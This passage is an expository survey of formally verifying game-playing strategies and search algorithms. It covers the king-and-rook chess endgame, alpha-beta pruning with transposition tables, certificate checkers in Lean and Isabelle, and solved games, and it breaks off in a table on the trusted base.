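URSA can list every counterexample to a false lemma, which helps in repairing rules. However, it cannot express the induction that joins the lemmas into a theorem, so that step must be proved on paper. Isabelle/HOL can express this induction, and it sends the lemmas to Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 handles integers directly, while a SAT solver needs them encoded as true-or-false variables.

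| Method | What it establishes | Running time | What one learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward analysis in C | the strategy wins from every position on a board of one size | 5 s | the longest game, and positions where the rules fail |
| SAT solving with URSA | each of the six lemmas on a board of one size | 316 s, plus 559 s for the function | why the strategy makes progress, and all counterexamples to a false lemma |
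| Isabelle/HOL with Z3 | the complete theorem, for boards of any size from 4 × 4 | 136 s or 2,202 s for the lemmas, plus 259 s for the rest | how the lemmas fit together, and which definitions everything depends on |

The two times for Isabelle differ because Isabelle accepts Z3's answers unchecked in the shorter run, but reconstructs and checks Z3's proofs in the longer one. The human effort also differs, with about 1,000 lines in the C file, 2,000 in the URSA file and 7,800 in the Isabelle files. Janičić and colleagues spent most of their time correcting errors that counterexamples had revealed, and for this they preferred the fast program to the reliable one.

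The solver takes 218 seconds to confirm Lemma 4, that rook home and rook safe occur only in the first three moves, but its proof doesn't explain why. Janičić and colleagues split the lemma into three statements, which take 58 seconds altogether: White plays rook safe only on the first move, plays rook home later in the game only immediately after rook safe or rook home, and never plays rook home three times in a row. They then described the positions themselves. After two rook-home moves, for example, the rook divides the kings, is not exposed and leaves a room of more than 2. Bratko had already found this condition in 1978, but left out a requirement about check that turned out to be necessary. The lemmas about such conditions take less than ten seconds, and a person could prove some of them by hand.

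### Boards of any size

When Janičić and colleagues ran the backward analysis on smaller boards, they found positions on 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 boards where no rule applied. They relaxed the condition that keeps the white king off the edge, so that the king only has to avoid the edge where the black king stands. They also added an eighth rule, another way to bring the rook to safety, which White needs only on these two boards.

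Large boards pose a different problem, because showing that White may play an approach requires showing that no squeeze is possible, which means considering every rook move. The rook has 14 moves on an ordinary board but 1,998 on a 1,000 × 1,000 board. The backward analysis also slows down, from 5 seconds on the ordinary board to 847 seconds on a 16 × 16 board, which has more than 14 million positions with White to move.

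The solution came from studying the largest possible squeeze, because if that one is not available, no squeeze is. The rook must stay at least as close to its own king as to the black king, so the largest squeeze often puts it exactly halfway. On move 2 of the game above, the kings were on columns e and c, and the rook went to column d. Working through all such cases gives 16 candidate squares for the rook, however large the board is. The other rules need fewer, for example four squares for "mate now" and eight for any king move.

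Every condition then has a fixed length and contains only sums and comparisons, even when the board size is a variable n. An SMT solver for linear arithmetic can therefore prove each lemma for all n ≥ 4 at once. A SAT solver cannot do this, because it needs a fixed number of true-or-false variables for each coordinate.

### What the theorem says about real chess

The proof so far covers a small model with three pieces, in which a position consists of their squares, the player to move, and whether Black has captured the rook. Some definitions are simplified to fit this model. For example, the rook attacks the black king if they are on the same rank or file and the white king is not between them. This definition would be wrong in ordinary chess, where other pieces could also block the rook.

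Janičić and colleagues therefore wrote a second, more general set of definitions in Isabelle, which covers all pieces except pawns and follows earlier work by Joe Hurd on verified endgame databases. A mapping takes each position p of the small model to a general position p̂. They proved that:

- p is legal in the small model exactly when p̂ is legal in general chess;
- White or Black can move from p to q exactly when the general rules allow the move from p̂ to q̂;
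- p is checkmate exactly when p̂ is;
- every legal move from p̂ leads to a position that the small model can represent.

The last condition ensures that the model includes every reply available to Black. Together these facts extend the theorem to general chess. Any game of general chess that starts with these three pieces has a matching game in the small model, and White mates in both. Nobody can prove this link within C or URSA, so people have to check it by reading the definitions carefully.

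The general definitions are simpler than the laws of chess, but most of the omissions don't affect the result here. Pawn rules are irrelevant because there are no pawns on the board and none can appear. White could castle in some positions, but the strategy never does, so the model can leave castling out. Omitting a legal move by Black would be a serious flaw, but a lone king cannot castle. The model also accepts some positions that no real game can reach, which makes the theorem slightly stronger than necessary.

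The fifty-move rule allows a player to claim a draw if each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Neither Niblett's model nor that of Janičić and colleagues includes the rule, so the theorem that White eventually mates does not by itself exclude a draw. Janičić and colleagues argue that the rule is irrelevant because White mates within 33 moves. This is right if the count begins when the ending does, as it would after the capture of the last other piece. But if a program takes over after each side has already made 20 moves with only these three pieces on the board, 30 moves remain and the strategy may need 33. The bound guarantees a win only if no more than 17 moves have already counted towards the limit.

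The 33-move bound also applies only to the function, which always plays the largest squeeze. A program that follows the relation but chooses small squeezes will still mate, though perhaps not within that many moves. Neither version finds the shortest win. With perfect play, White never needs more than 16 moves. On a 12 × 12 board, the strategy can take 109 half-moves, 55 of them by White, so Black could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule even though the theorem about checkmate is still true.

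## Proofs about search: minimax, pruning and stored results

The king-and-rook strategy fits in a table of seven rules. Most classical chess engines have no such table and choose moves only by searching ahead for the one with the best score, so a proof about such an engine is mostly a proof that its search returns the right score. Search finds what Diaconescu (2024), in *Computational Modelling for Combinatorial Game Strategies*, calls an implicit strategy, which simply picks a move at each point of the game tree (the tree of all possible continuations), rather than an explicit strategy, which consists of general rules.

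### Minimax and negamax

Every finished position has a score, which one player, Max, wants to be high and the other, Min, wants to be low. The minimax value of a finished position is its score. If Max is to move, the value of the position is the highest value among the positions Max can move to. If Min is to move, it is the lowest value among the positions Min can move to. The minimax value is the highest score Max can guarantee, however Min plays.

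When the only scores are 1 for a win by Max and 0 for anything else, taking the highest score is equivalent to "or" and taking the lowest is equivalent to "and". Diaconescu uses this form to prove a version of Ernst Zermelo's theorem: in a finite game without chance in which the players alternate, if one player has no winning strategy, the other has a strategy that never loses. The same equations run as a program that, given the rules of a particular game, computes whether a player can force a win. The program finds the same positions as the fixpoint that De Giacomo and colleagues use, but works forwards from the position in question.

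If an agent can search the whole game, its correctness theorem has a short proof. Suppose the agent always plays a move with the best minimax value, and the first position is worth at least a draw to it. Its move keeps the position's value, because that value is the best that any move offers. No reply can lower the value, because it is calculated by assuming the reply that is worst for the agent. "Worth at least a draw" is therefore an invariant, so the agent never loses. If the first position is won and the game has to end, the agent wins. Chess positions can repeat, so a chess agent could keep moving among won positions without winning, like Niblett's value-preserving programs.

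Most engines use a variant called negamax, which needs only one function because it scores each position from the viewpoint of the player to move:

value(p) = the maximum of −value(q) over all positions q that one move can reach from p.

In the game with 21 counters, a player who faces an empty pile has lost, so value(0) = −1. A player facing 1, 2 or 3 counters can take them all, so these piles are worth 1. With four counters, every move leaves the opponent a pile worth 1, so value(4) = −1. Continuing this way gives −1 for exactly the multiples of four, the pattern that the game's invariant describes.

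Nipkow (2024), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, a collection of Isabelle proofs, found that negamax needs only two properties of the minus sign: −(−x) = x and −min(x, y) = max(−x, −y). Both hold for real numbers but may fail for machine integers. In many programming languages, negating the lowest 32-bit integer returns the same integer, which violates the second property when x is that integer and y is 0. The theorem therefore does not cover an engine that uses this integer as its "minus infinity".

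### Alpha-beta pruning

*Functional Data Structures and Algorithms* (Nipkow, 2025) explains pruning with the following tree. Max moves first, then Min, then Max again, and the bottom row contains the scores.

```
                  Max: 3
            /                \
       Min: 3                Min: 1
       /    \                /    \
  Max: 3    Max: 9      Max: 1    Max: 7
   /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
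  2    3    5    9      0    1    7    5
```

Plain minimax reads all eight scores. Alpha-beta pruning, which dates from the late 1950s, finds the same value after reading five. It tracks α, the score that Max is already sure of, and β, the score that Min is already sure of. They form the window (α, β), which starts as (−∞, ∞).

1. The search reads 2 and 3. Max would choose 3 there, so Min can hold Max to 3, and β becomes 3 for Min's other option.
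2. In that option the search reads 5. Max would get at least 5, so Min will not go there, and the search skips the 9.
3. The left half is worth 3, so α becomes 3 for the right half.
4. The search reads 0 and 1. Min can hold Max to 1 in the right half, but Max already has 3 on the left. The search skips the 7 and the last 5.

### Which results are acceptable

In step 2, the search returns 5 for a position whose minimax value is 9. This does no harm, since Min avoids the position either way, but it means that "the search always returns the minimax value" is false for positions inside the tree. A proof by induction needs a statement that holds for every position and every window. Let v be the minimax value and r the number returned by a search with window (α, β), where α < β. The result is acceptable if

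- r ≤ α implies v ≤ r,
- α < r < β implies v = r, and
- r ≥ β implies v ≥ r.

So a result inside the window is exact, a result at or below the window's lower end is an upper bound on the position's value, and a result at or above its upper end is a lower bound. The search in step 2 had the window (−∞, 3), so its result of 5 shows only that the position is worth at least 5. With the widest possible window, the result is always exact, which is the property we want for the whole tree.

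Nipkow proved in Isabelle that alpha-beta pruning satisfies this condition. The central case of the induction is a position where Max is to move and the final result r lies inside the window. Suppose the first move returned r₁. If r₁ ≤ α, the first move is worth at most α, so r came from the remaining moves and is their exact value by the induction hypothesis. If r₁ > α, the search examined the remaining moves with α raised to r₁. If r is then greater than r₁, it is the exact value of the remaining moves. If r equals r₁, it is the exact value of the first move, and the others are worth no more. In each case r is the maximum of the moves' values.

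The proofs also contradict an earlier claim about the algorithm. In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved a weaker condition, which has v ≤ α in the first line and v ≥ β in the third. In 1983 John Fishburn proposed a "fail-soft" version and presented the stronger condition as its advantage over the usual "fail-hard" version. Nipkow proved that fail-hard satisfies the stronger condition too. Both versions search the same part of the tree, but they differ in that the fail-soft result is at least as close to the minimax value and sometimes closer. In the right half of the tree above, which has the window (3, ∞) and is worth 1, fail-soft returns 1 and fail-hard returns 3.

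Plain minimax also satisfies all of these conditions, so they don't require the search to skip anything. Nipkow (2024), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified*, reports a case where this mattered. In a much-cited 1989 paper, John Hughes derived a pruning program from the definition of minimax. It looked simpler than ordinary alpha-beta pruning, so Nipkow suspected that it might prune too little, and Hughes confirmed this by comparing the two programs with a random testing tool. Hughes's program prunes only with bounds from the level directly above, whereas real alpha-beta pruning passes bounds down through any number of levels. Nipkow says that Knuth and Moore had already listed this as a frequent mistake, which Knuth had also made.

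### Storing results in a table

Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so engines store the results of earlier searches in a transposition table. Many of these results are only bounds, so each entry has a flag that marks it as exact, a lower bound or an upper bound.

A stored bound can save work even if it doesn't determine the position's value v. Suppose an earlier search showed that v ≥ s, and the engine now searches the same position with a window (α, β), where α < s < β. Nipkow proves that it may use the narrower window (s, β). If the search returns r > s, the result is acceptable for the original window for the same reasons as for the narrower one. If r ≤ s, then v ≤ r by the first line of the condition and v ≥ s by the stored bound, so r, s and v are equal and the result is exact.

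This argument combines a fact about v from the table with one from the new search. It works only if v is the same number in both, which is true if every search reaches the end of the game tree.

Chess engines can't search every line to the end of the game, so they stop after a certain number of half-moves, called the depth, and use an evaluation function to estimate how good the position is. Nipkow's proofs start from a finished tree in which some scores may already be such estimates, so they don't describe where the search stops. In an engine, a position has a separate value v_d for each depth d. An engine normally accepts a stored result if it came from a search at least as deep as the one it needs, since a deeper search is usually more informative. The stored result may therefore be about v₄ while the new search is computing v₂.

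The usual correctness statement, that the search returns v_d or an acceptable bound on it, is now false even for sensible programs. If an engine searching to depth 6 reuses a stored result from a deeper search, it looks further ahead in that part of the tree than elsewhere. Its answer can then differ from v₆ because it is better founded.

### Witness trees

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering addressed this problem in 2025 (revised 2026) using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes what each function requires and guarantees, along with invariants for its loops, much as in Hoare's method. The verifier then tries to prove these automatically.

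Instead of comparing the result with v_d, they ask whether some tree justifies it. A result r for a position p, a window (α, β) and a depth d is correct if there is a witness, a tree that meets three conditions:

1. It contains every continuation of p up to depth d. The search may not ignore anything within the depth it was asked for.
2. It may go deeper in some places, but only by adding positions from the real game tree. Where it continues from a position, it has to include all legal moves, because otherwise it could leave out a good reply.
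3. The result r is acceptable for the witness. That is, the three-case condition holds for r and the original window, with v as the minimax value of the witness.

The witness exists only in the proof. The loop over possible moves has the invariant that, after it has examined i moves, some expanded tree justifies the best score so far. The proof also requires all table entries to be valid, and shows that the search keeps them valid. The proof holds whichever valid entries the table contains, so an engine may delete or overwrite any of them.

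Because several witnesses may exist, the criterion can allow several answers for the same position, window and depth. The specification is therefore a relation, as the king-and-rook strategy was before its authors turned it into a function. Two runs of a correct program can return different scores if their tables contain different entries.

Wesselink and his co-authors applied the criterion to two published algorithms that combine negamax, alpha-beta pruning, a depth limit and a table. One uses a stored bound only if it ends the search immediately, for example a lower bound that is at least β. Dafny verified this cutoff-only algorithm. The proof is about 850 lines long, takes about four seconds to check, and is the first for a search of this kind. The other algorithm, from Marsland's *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (1986), also uses stored bounds to narrow the window, as in Nipkow's lemma,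 and the proof failed for this algorithm.

### The counterexample

The failed proof pointed to the problem. One case remained that the verifier could not exclude: the result lies inside the original window, but not above the α that the table has raised. Wesselink and his co-authors searched by hand for a game tree in which this happens, and found one. A tree with the following scores behaves as they describe:

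```
v (Max to move)
├── b (Min to move)
│   └── c (Max to move; estimate 0)
│       ├── d: 3
│       └── h: 4
└── e (Min to move)
    ├── f: 2
    └── g: 1
```

At depth 2, the search stops at c, f and g. Position b is worth 0 and e is worth 1, the lower of 2 and 1, so v is worth 1. A deeper search continues past c, where Max can choose 4, so b and v are both worth 4.

Suppose the table contains a lower bound of 3 for v from a search of depth 4, and the engine now searches v to depth 2 with the window (0, 5).

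| Step | Marsland's algorithm | Cutoff-only algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Look up v | raises α from 0 to 3 | ignores the entry, because 3 is less than 5 |
| Search b | 0 | 0 |
| Search e | reads 2 at f and stops, because 2 is below α = 3 | reads 2 at f and 1 at g, so e is worth 1 |
| Result for v | 2 | 1 |

Only two trees can be witnesses here, because c is the only position at depth 2 from which the game continues. The tree that stops at c has value 1, and the full tree has value 4. A result strictly between 0 and 5 must equal the value of one of these trees, so a result of 2 has no witness.

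When Marsland's algorithm searches the narrowed window (3, 5), a result of 2 means "at most 2", which is correct at depth 2. But the code that called the search used the window (0, 5), and treats any number inside it as exact. This confusion is impossible in Nipkow's lemma, because a value can't be both at least 3 and at most 2. With a depth limit, the two bounds don't contradict each other, because the first is about v₄ and the second is about v₂.

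A search can also produce this table entry itself. Wesselink and his co-authors showed this by extending the example to a search that starts with an empty table, at depth 6 and with the window (0, 5). The search reaches v twice. The first time, four half-moves of depth remain and the window is (0, 2). The search reads the 3 at d, stops because this is above the window, and stores 3 as a lower bound. The second time, two half-moves remain and the window is (0, 5), as in the table above. The whole search then returns 2 as an exact value, again without a witness.

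Wesselink and his co-authors added the remaining differences between the two algorithms to the cutoff-only algorithm one at a time and repeated the proof. The proof still held when the algorithm kept an old entry that was deeper than the new one. It also held for fail-soft search, although some lemmas needed changes. The third difference is that Marsland's algorithm sets the flags by comparing the result with the current α instead of the original one. An exact result raises α to its own value, so it also passes the test for an upper bound. The proof held again after they changed the order of the tests. The criterion therefore fails because of the narrowing of the window.

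### Is the algorithm wrong, or the criterion?

When earlier proofs in this field failed, the claim was either false or needed a stronger assumption. In this case, it is unclear whether the claim that Marsland's algorithm is correct can be saved. Wesselink and his colleagues leave open whether the algorithm is at fault or correctness needs a different definition.

The result of 2 is strange because Min, who is to move at e, can reach a score of 1 within the search depth. However, the table already holds a lower bound of 3 for v from a deeper search, and the "correct" answer of 1 is even further from that bound than 2 is. An engine could respect the bound by returning 3, but this would also fail the criterion, since neither witness has the value 3. Warnock and Wendroff (1988) had proposed respecting the bounds in the table to remove one of the inconsistencies that tables introduce into alpha-beta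 search.

Programmers knew about such inconsistencies from experience. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Search Instability* describes searches that contradict each other when an engine repeats them with a different window. In *Transposition Tables & Search instability*, a programmer called Edmund had no trouble when he used stored values only for cutoffs, but got contradictory results when he also used them to adjust the window. The proofs distinguish between these two policies. Marsland's published code contains a warning, quoted in the forum thread *Transposition table bug*, that updating the bounds is not valid in selective search, which leaves out some of the moves. The counterexample shows that the problem also arises when the search considers every move.

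One remedy is to accept a stored result only if its depth is exactly the depth required. Robert Hyatt, a computer chess programmer, mentions this option in a reply to Z in *Transposition table induced search instability*. The table and the search then refer to the same v_d, and Nipkow's argument works again for each depth, as long as the value of a position doesn't depend on how play reached it. (In chess it can, because of draws by repetition.) But the engine would have to discard its deeper results, and Hyatt thought it right to play a move that a deeper result supports, even if a new search can't confirm it. The witness criterion permits the use of deeper information but doesn't require it, so someone who agrees with Hyatt will want a specification that rewards it.

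Many engines also use shortcuts that no theorem of this kind could cover. In the forum thread *Only alphabeta engine* (2025), the engine author H. G. Muller points out that several common shortcuts, such as searching moves late in the list less deeply, can change the result of a fixed-depth search. These methods violate the first condition on a witness by design, since they leave out continuations within the required depth. Programmers use them because they expect the time saved to outweigh the occasional mistake.

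### The evaluation function

All the theorems about depth-limited search take the evaluation function as given. For example, a short specification for the verification tool Why3, also called *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, declares a function that assigns a whole number to each position and requires only that the number lie between two fixed limits. The proof holds for every such function, including one that scores lost positions above won ones.

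An agent with this guarantee can still lose the counter game from a winning position. Suppose it faces 21 counters and searches three moves ahead, and its evaluation function scores every unfinished position 0. No game can end within three moves, so taking one, two or three counters scores 0 in every case. This is the correct minimax value for that depth and function, so a verified search must return it. But only taking one counter wins against a perfect opponent. If the agent breaks ties by taking as many counters as it can, it leaves 18, the opponent takes two, and the agent faces 16, which is a losing position.

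The evaluation function could instead give −1 to the player to move if the number of counters is a multiple of four, and 1 otherwise. With this function, the agent wins every game from 21 counters, even if it looks only one move ahead. The search and the theorem about it are unchanged. Proving that this agent wins requires a proof that the evaluation function is right, and that proof is the invariant argument about multiples of four.

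Searching further can make up for a poor evaluation function if the search reaches the end of the game. With a score of 0 for all unfinished positions, the first agent would need to search ten moves ahead to find that taking two or three counters loses by force, and would then take one. No chess engine can search every line from the starting position to the end of the game, so its choice of move depends on estimates. These come from a formula that people wrote, for instance by assigning points to pieces, or from a trained neural network. In both cases, a proof that the search picks the move with the best score does not show that the move avoids a loss.

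## Checking a strategy that an untrusted program has found

In the proofs so far, people either wrote the decision rules themselves or tried to prove a search program correct. Fast search programs are long and full of shortcuts, and Marsland's algorithm shows that even defining their correctness can be hard. People can use such a program without proving anything about it if it outputs a certificate with its strategy, which is data that a much simpler program can use to confirm that the strategy works.

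### Candidate, certificate, checker, theorem

The method has four steps:

1. *Candidate.* Any program proposes a strategy. It may search, guess or use a neural network.
2. *Certificate.* The program writes the strategy down in an agreed form, for example as a table with a move for each position.
3. *Checker.* A small program goes through the certificate and answers yes or no.
4. *Theorem.* Somebody has proved in a proof assistant that the checker is sound, meaning that if it answers yes, the strategy wins. A yes for a particular certificate then gives a theorem about that strategy.

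In the game with 21 counters, the certificate could be a table with a move for each of the 16 piles the agent can face. The checker confirms that 21 is in the table, that every listed move is legal, and that each move either takes the last counter or leaves a pile from which every reply by the opponent leads to another pile in the table. Since the pile shrinks with every move, an agent that follows a table that passes these tests always wins.

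Suppose the program made a mistake and wrote a table in which the agent takes two counters from a pile of seven. The opponent can then take one of the remaining five, leaving four. The table has no entry for four, so the checker rejects the table. Adding an entry for four would not help, because whatever the agent takes, the opponent can take the rest and leave the agent with no legal move.

The soundness theorem covers every possible certificate, so a fault in the finder can prevent a proof but cannot produce a false theorem. Isabelle treated the solver Z3 as an untrusted finder in the same way when it reconstructed Z3's proofs about the king and rook endgame. Mistakes in G or C remain possible because the soundness theorem is stated in terms of them.

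### Chess endings in a theorem prover

An early step in this direction dealt with endgame databases, which record, for every position with certain pieces, whether White can force mate and in how many moves. Programs build these databases by working backwards from mate, and people used to check them mainly by comparing one database with another.

Such databases have contained errors. Hurd and Haworth, in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, describe a program that failed to record checkmates in endings where the longest forced mate takes one move. The mistake affected seven four-piece databases, 35 five-piece databases and many six-piece ones. A widely used set of databases came with a test program, but that program shared 80% of its code with the one that built them, so it could have missed a mistake in the shared code.

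*Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (Hurd, 2005) derives endgame databases from the rules of chess in the proof assistant HOL4. It defines a forced win by a fixpoint, as for noughts and crosses, starting from the checkmates and counting the moves. The definition adds the condition that, with Black to move, a position counts as won for White only if Black is in checkmate or has a legal move. Without this condition, stalemate would count as a win for White.

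The sets of won positions are too large to list in a theorem, so Hurd stored each one as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests whether a position is in the set through yes-or-no questions about its squares. HOL4 and a program for calculating with these diagrams derived each new set from the previous one. They covered all endings with up to four pieces and no pawns in 18,540 seconds, using 82,713,188 elementary inference steps. The theorems include the 16-move limit for perfect play with king and rook against king.

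The proof assistant also prevented the calculation from stopping too early, as a program without this check might. With king, queen and rook against king, the sets stop growing after six moves, but the calculation had to continue to 16 because Black can capture the queen and the remaining ending can take that long. HOL4 accepted the bound of six only after the longer calculation found no further positions.

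Hurd's method does not fully separate finding a strategy from checking it. Its theorems depend on decision-diagram calculations that HOL4 did not check. The diagrams also became too large for endings with more pieces.

### Winning on a board of any size

A proof about the square achievement game separates finding a strategy from checking it. In this game, two players take turns claiming cells of an n × n grid, and the first to hold all four corners of a square with horizontal and vertical sides wins. In *The Square Achievement Game on N × N Boards*, Reid (2026) proved in Lean that the first player can force a win exactly when n is at least 5.

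For boards from 6 × 6 upwards, a single rule wins. It tries to build a plus, which consists of a centre and four cells at equal distances above, below, left and right of it. In this example, X is the first player:

```
O . . . . .
. O X * . .
. X X X . .
. O X * . .
. . . . O .
. . . . . .
```

X already held the centre and the arm below it. X then took the left arm, threatening to complete a square, and O had to block. Taking the upper arm forced another block. X has just taken the right arm, which creates two threats, marked with asterisks, and O can stop only one.

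The Lean proof defines "the first player can win", which Reid calls `P1CanWin`, inductively. It holds in a position with the first player to move if there is a legal move that does one of two things:

- It completes a square.
- It leaves the second player at least one reply, no reply completes a square for the second player, and `P1CanWin` holds again after every reply.

"Inductively" means that a finite tree of such steps must establish the claim. A strategy that postpones its win forever therefore doesn't satisfy the definition, and the proof needs no separate termination measure. The requirement of at least one reply has the same purpose as Hurd's condition on stalemate. Without this requirement, a full board with no square would count as a win.

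`P1CanWin` means only that some winning strategy exists. To make a claim about a particular strategy σ, Reid defines `WinsWith σ n h`, which means that σ wins on the n × n board from the history h, the list of moves so far. Its definition is the same as that of `P1CanWin`, except that the move at each step must be the one σ gives.

Checking every reply would take far too long on large boards, so the checker tries all possibilities only for the second player's first two replies. On a 6 × 6 board, there are 35 × 33 = 1,155 such pairs. After that, every move of Reid's rule either wins or makes a threat, so the checker tries only the replies that block a threat. It also confirms that the second player never has a threat after one of the rule's moves, since otherwise the second player could win instead of blocking.

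The soundness proof also has to cover the replies the checker skips. If the second player ignores a threat, the first player can complete a square, which is enough for `P1CanWin` but not for `WinsWith`, because σ might play elsewhere. The soundness theorem therefore assumes `TakesWinsOn`, which requires σ to complete a square whenever it can, as long as all the first player's stones lie in the 6 × 6 corner where the rule plays. Reid proved separately that the rule meets this requirement.

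The checker ran on every board from 6 × 6 to 17 × 17, taking 0.9 seconds on the smallest and 72 on the largest. For larger boards, Reid proved that a game can be copied move by move onto a 23 × 23 board. The only difficulty is that two distant stones of the second player might form three corners of a square with a stone inside the 6 × 6 corner, creating a threat the rule cannot detect. The rule avoids this by never forcing the second player to block on that third corner. One 499-second run on the 23 × 23 board and 176 short runs for the special cases cover all the remaining boards.

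The 5 × 5 board needs a table instead of the rule, because some positions require a move that makes no threat. A solver searched 179 million positions to find the table. The solver itself didn't need a correctness proof, because a second checker took 1.5 seconds to go through every game the table allows. Reid's own Python programs, which helped to find the rule, are not part of the proof either. They show that the rule always wins by the 17th half-move, but the Lean theorem doesn't include this bound.

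Earlier work on the game shows why the separation is useful. The search program in the 2011 versions of a paper by Jenrich contained an error, which Jenrich corrected in 2012. In August 2026 Adler announced that searches had found first-player wins on all boards from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14, but certified full strategy trees only for the two smallest.

### A formal proof from an AI system

The untrusted program can also write the proof. In the transversal game, a player wins by being the first to own n cells of an n × n grid with no two in the same row or column. *The transversal achievement game on a square grid* (Guan, 2026) gives a strategy with which the player who moves first wins for every n ≥ 4. Ranđelović had already proved this result in another way.

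The first player begins by taking n − 1 cells in different rows and columns, which leaves one row and one column without any of the first player's stones. The cell where they cross would complete the set, so the opponent has to take it. The first player then makes one more threat, which the opponent also has to block, and finally two threats at once. While the first player is collecting the n − 1 cells, the strategy maintains the invariant that after each of the first player's moves, the opponent has no stone in any cell whose row and column are both free of the first player's stones.

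Guan produced the Lean proof with the help of Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems. Here the formal proof is the certificate, and the checker is Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks each step. The kernel would have rejected the proof if Aristotle had made a mistake in the reasoning, but it would not have caught a mistake in the definition of the game or the statement of the theorem.

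The strategy wins by half-move 2n + 3. Guan's formalized theorem establishes who wins but does not include this bound, which has a separate proof on paper. Guan also ran the strategy against every defence on boards with n = 4, 5 and 6. For n = 6, this covered 75,799,185 different games and took 5,725 seconds. Every game ended by half-move 2n + 3, but only the proof on paper covers all board sizes.

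### Connect Four from six openings

*On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (Berzack and Katz, 2025) describes a Connect Four agent written with language models. The program consists of many small modules, each of which requests or blocks certain moves. A model checker, which explores all reachable states of a program, searched for games the agent loses. Berzack and Katz showed these games to the language model and asked it to improve the strategy. In one game, the opponent had three discs on a diagonal with both ends open. The language model didn't recognise the problem, but it wrote a suitable defence after they explained it.

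The whole game has too many states for this model checker. Berzack and Katz therefore fixed the first moves of both players in six different ways, and verified that the agent wins from each of the resulting positions whatever the opponent does next. Each theorem has an extra premise, the opening, which together with G and A implies C. The theorems don't cover an opponent who leaves the opening early, and Berzack and Katz acknowledge that the agent can still lose.

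The agent also won all its games against three other programs. Two of these programs and the agent always play the same way, so each of those two matches amounted to a single game. The third program varied its play slightly and lost ten games.

The language model also wrote the modules that define the rules of the game and serve as G in the verification. Berzack and Katz reviewed these modules by hand.

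### A theorem about a table of win rates

Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, studied how to choose a deck for Pokémon Trading Card Game tournaments. They used a table, based on tournament results, of how often each of 14 types of deck beats each of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, here probabilities for choosing each deck, such that neither player can do better by changing only their own.

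Finding an equilibrium means solving an optimisation problem, but checking one is easy. Let x and y be the proposed probabilities and v the first player's average win rate when both players use them. The checker confirms two things:

- Against y, none of the 14 decks wins more often than v.
- Against x, none of the opponent's 14 decks holds the first player below v.

A mixture of decks can't do better than the best deck in it, so these 28 comparisons cover every possible mixture. A Python program proposed the probabilities, and Lean made the comparisons with exact fractions. The most popular deck, which made up 15.5% of the field, had probability zero in the equilibrium.

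The theorem is about the numbers in the table. Lean rejected several early versions because of errors in the table, and 11 of the 14 mistakes it caught during the project were wrongly copied win rates. But Lean can catch such an error only if it makes a stated claim false. If the Python program had calculated an equilibrium from the same faulty table, Lean would have accepted the result.

Even if the table is copied perfectly, its win rates are only estimates. Ramos and Soria varied them within their statistical uncertainty 10,000 times. The equilibrium contained exactly the same decks in only 2.1% of cases, though the most popular deck still had probability zero in 77.9%. These calculations also ran in Python, outside the formal proof. The theorem takes each deck's win rate as given, so it does not cover how to play the cards.

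### What has been checked in solved games

Much larger games have been solved without formal proofs. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) announced that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The computation took 18 years and combined a search from the opening with a database of 39 trillion endgame positions, according to History of Information. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* explains that the team searched from 19 representative openings and left out moves that could not affect the result, so the computation did not evaluate every position.

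Schaeffer and colleagues put the proof online and reported independent verification of important components. Hurd and Haworth report that when Schaeffer's team compared its endgame databases with those from a completely separate computation, it found errors in both. Boing Boing's *Checkers mathematically solved* (2007) quotes Schaeffer telling New Scientist that one mistake ten years earlier would have ruined all the later work. However, the result was not a theorem in a proof assistant, and no verified checker connected the rules of checkers to the claim of a draw. The same is true of Hiroki Takizawa's 2023 computation, which found that Othello is also a draw.

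Results on small Go boards show that choosing the form of a certificate can be difficult. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solved boards with up to 30 points under a rule that forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board. Under this rule, the same arrangement of stones can be won after one history and lost after another, so a table with one entry per arrangement is not enough. Kharma and Schintke proved on paper when a result remains valid after a different history, which reduced the work on the 3 × 7 board almost 6,000-fold. They regard certificates for such proofs as an open problem.

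They rely instead on about 78,000 tests, repeated computations and published code. Their results also depend heavily on G. On the 4 × 7 board, Black wins by 28 points under the rules that earlier solvers used but by only 12 under the new rule.

### Why the size of a certificate matters

A certificate for a winning strategy needs only one move for the agent in each position, but it has to cover every reply by the opponent. If the opponent always has b replies, there are bᵐ possible lines of play after m replies. A table of positions is smaller when many of these lines pass through the same positions. With 401 counters, there are 3¹⁰⁰ lines of play but only 301 pile sizes the agent can face. In most games, positions repeat less. On Go boards with at least two rows, Kharma and Schintke found that the work grows about tenfold for every two or three added points.

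Some certificates are too large to store. Schaeffer estimated that a table of every checkers position would need ten times more space than a supercomputer with tens of petabytes had, according to IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved*. Checking time is another limit. Hurd's calculation made about 4,500 inferences per second, so even a single inference for each of the 39 trillion endgame positions in checkers would take about 280 years. Computers are faster now, and a verified certificate checker that runs as an ordinary compiled program can avoid recording each inference. At a million positions per second, it would need about 15 months on one processor, though its compiler would then be part of the trusted base.

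A short rule can make a certificate unnecessary. In the counter game, a one-sentence rule about multiples of four replaces the table. Reid's rule takes about 250 lines of Lean, including the search it performs, and covers infinitely many boards. But someone has to find such a rule, and many games may not have one.

Hurd and Haworth considered it more promising, for large chess databases, to prove the generating program correct than to prove each entry correct. The entries would then need no certificates, but certificates were meant to avoid the work of proving the program correct. Hurd and Haworth judged that work too laborious for anything less than critical infrastructure.

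## What must still be trusted once the proof is checked

Once a proof assistant has accepted a proof, nobody has to doubt the steps from G and A to C. But people play against a program running on a computer, and the theorem applies to that program only if several other things, which nobody has proved, are also right. Together these form the *trusted base*.

### From the theorem to the running player

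Suppose visitors to a website play the 21-counter game against the agent from the invariant proof. The agent could still lose in at least five ways.

| What has to be right | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The specification expresses what people meant | Visitors play the version in which taking the last counter loses |
| The program follows the decision rule | The programmer slips, and the program takes two counters from a pile of seven |
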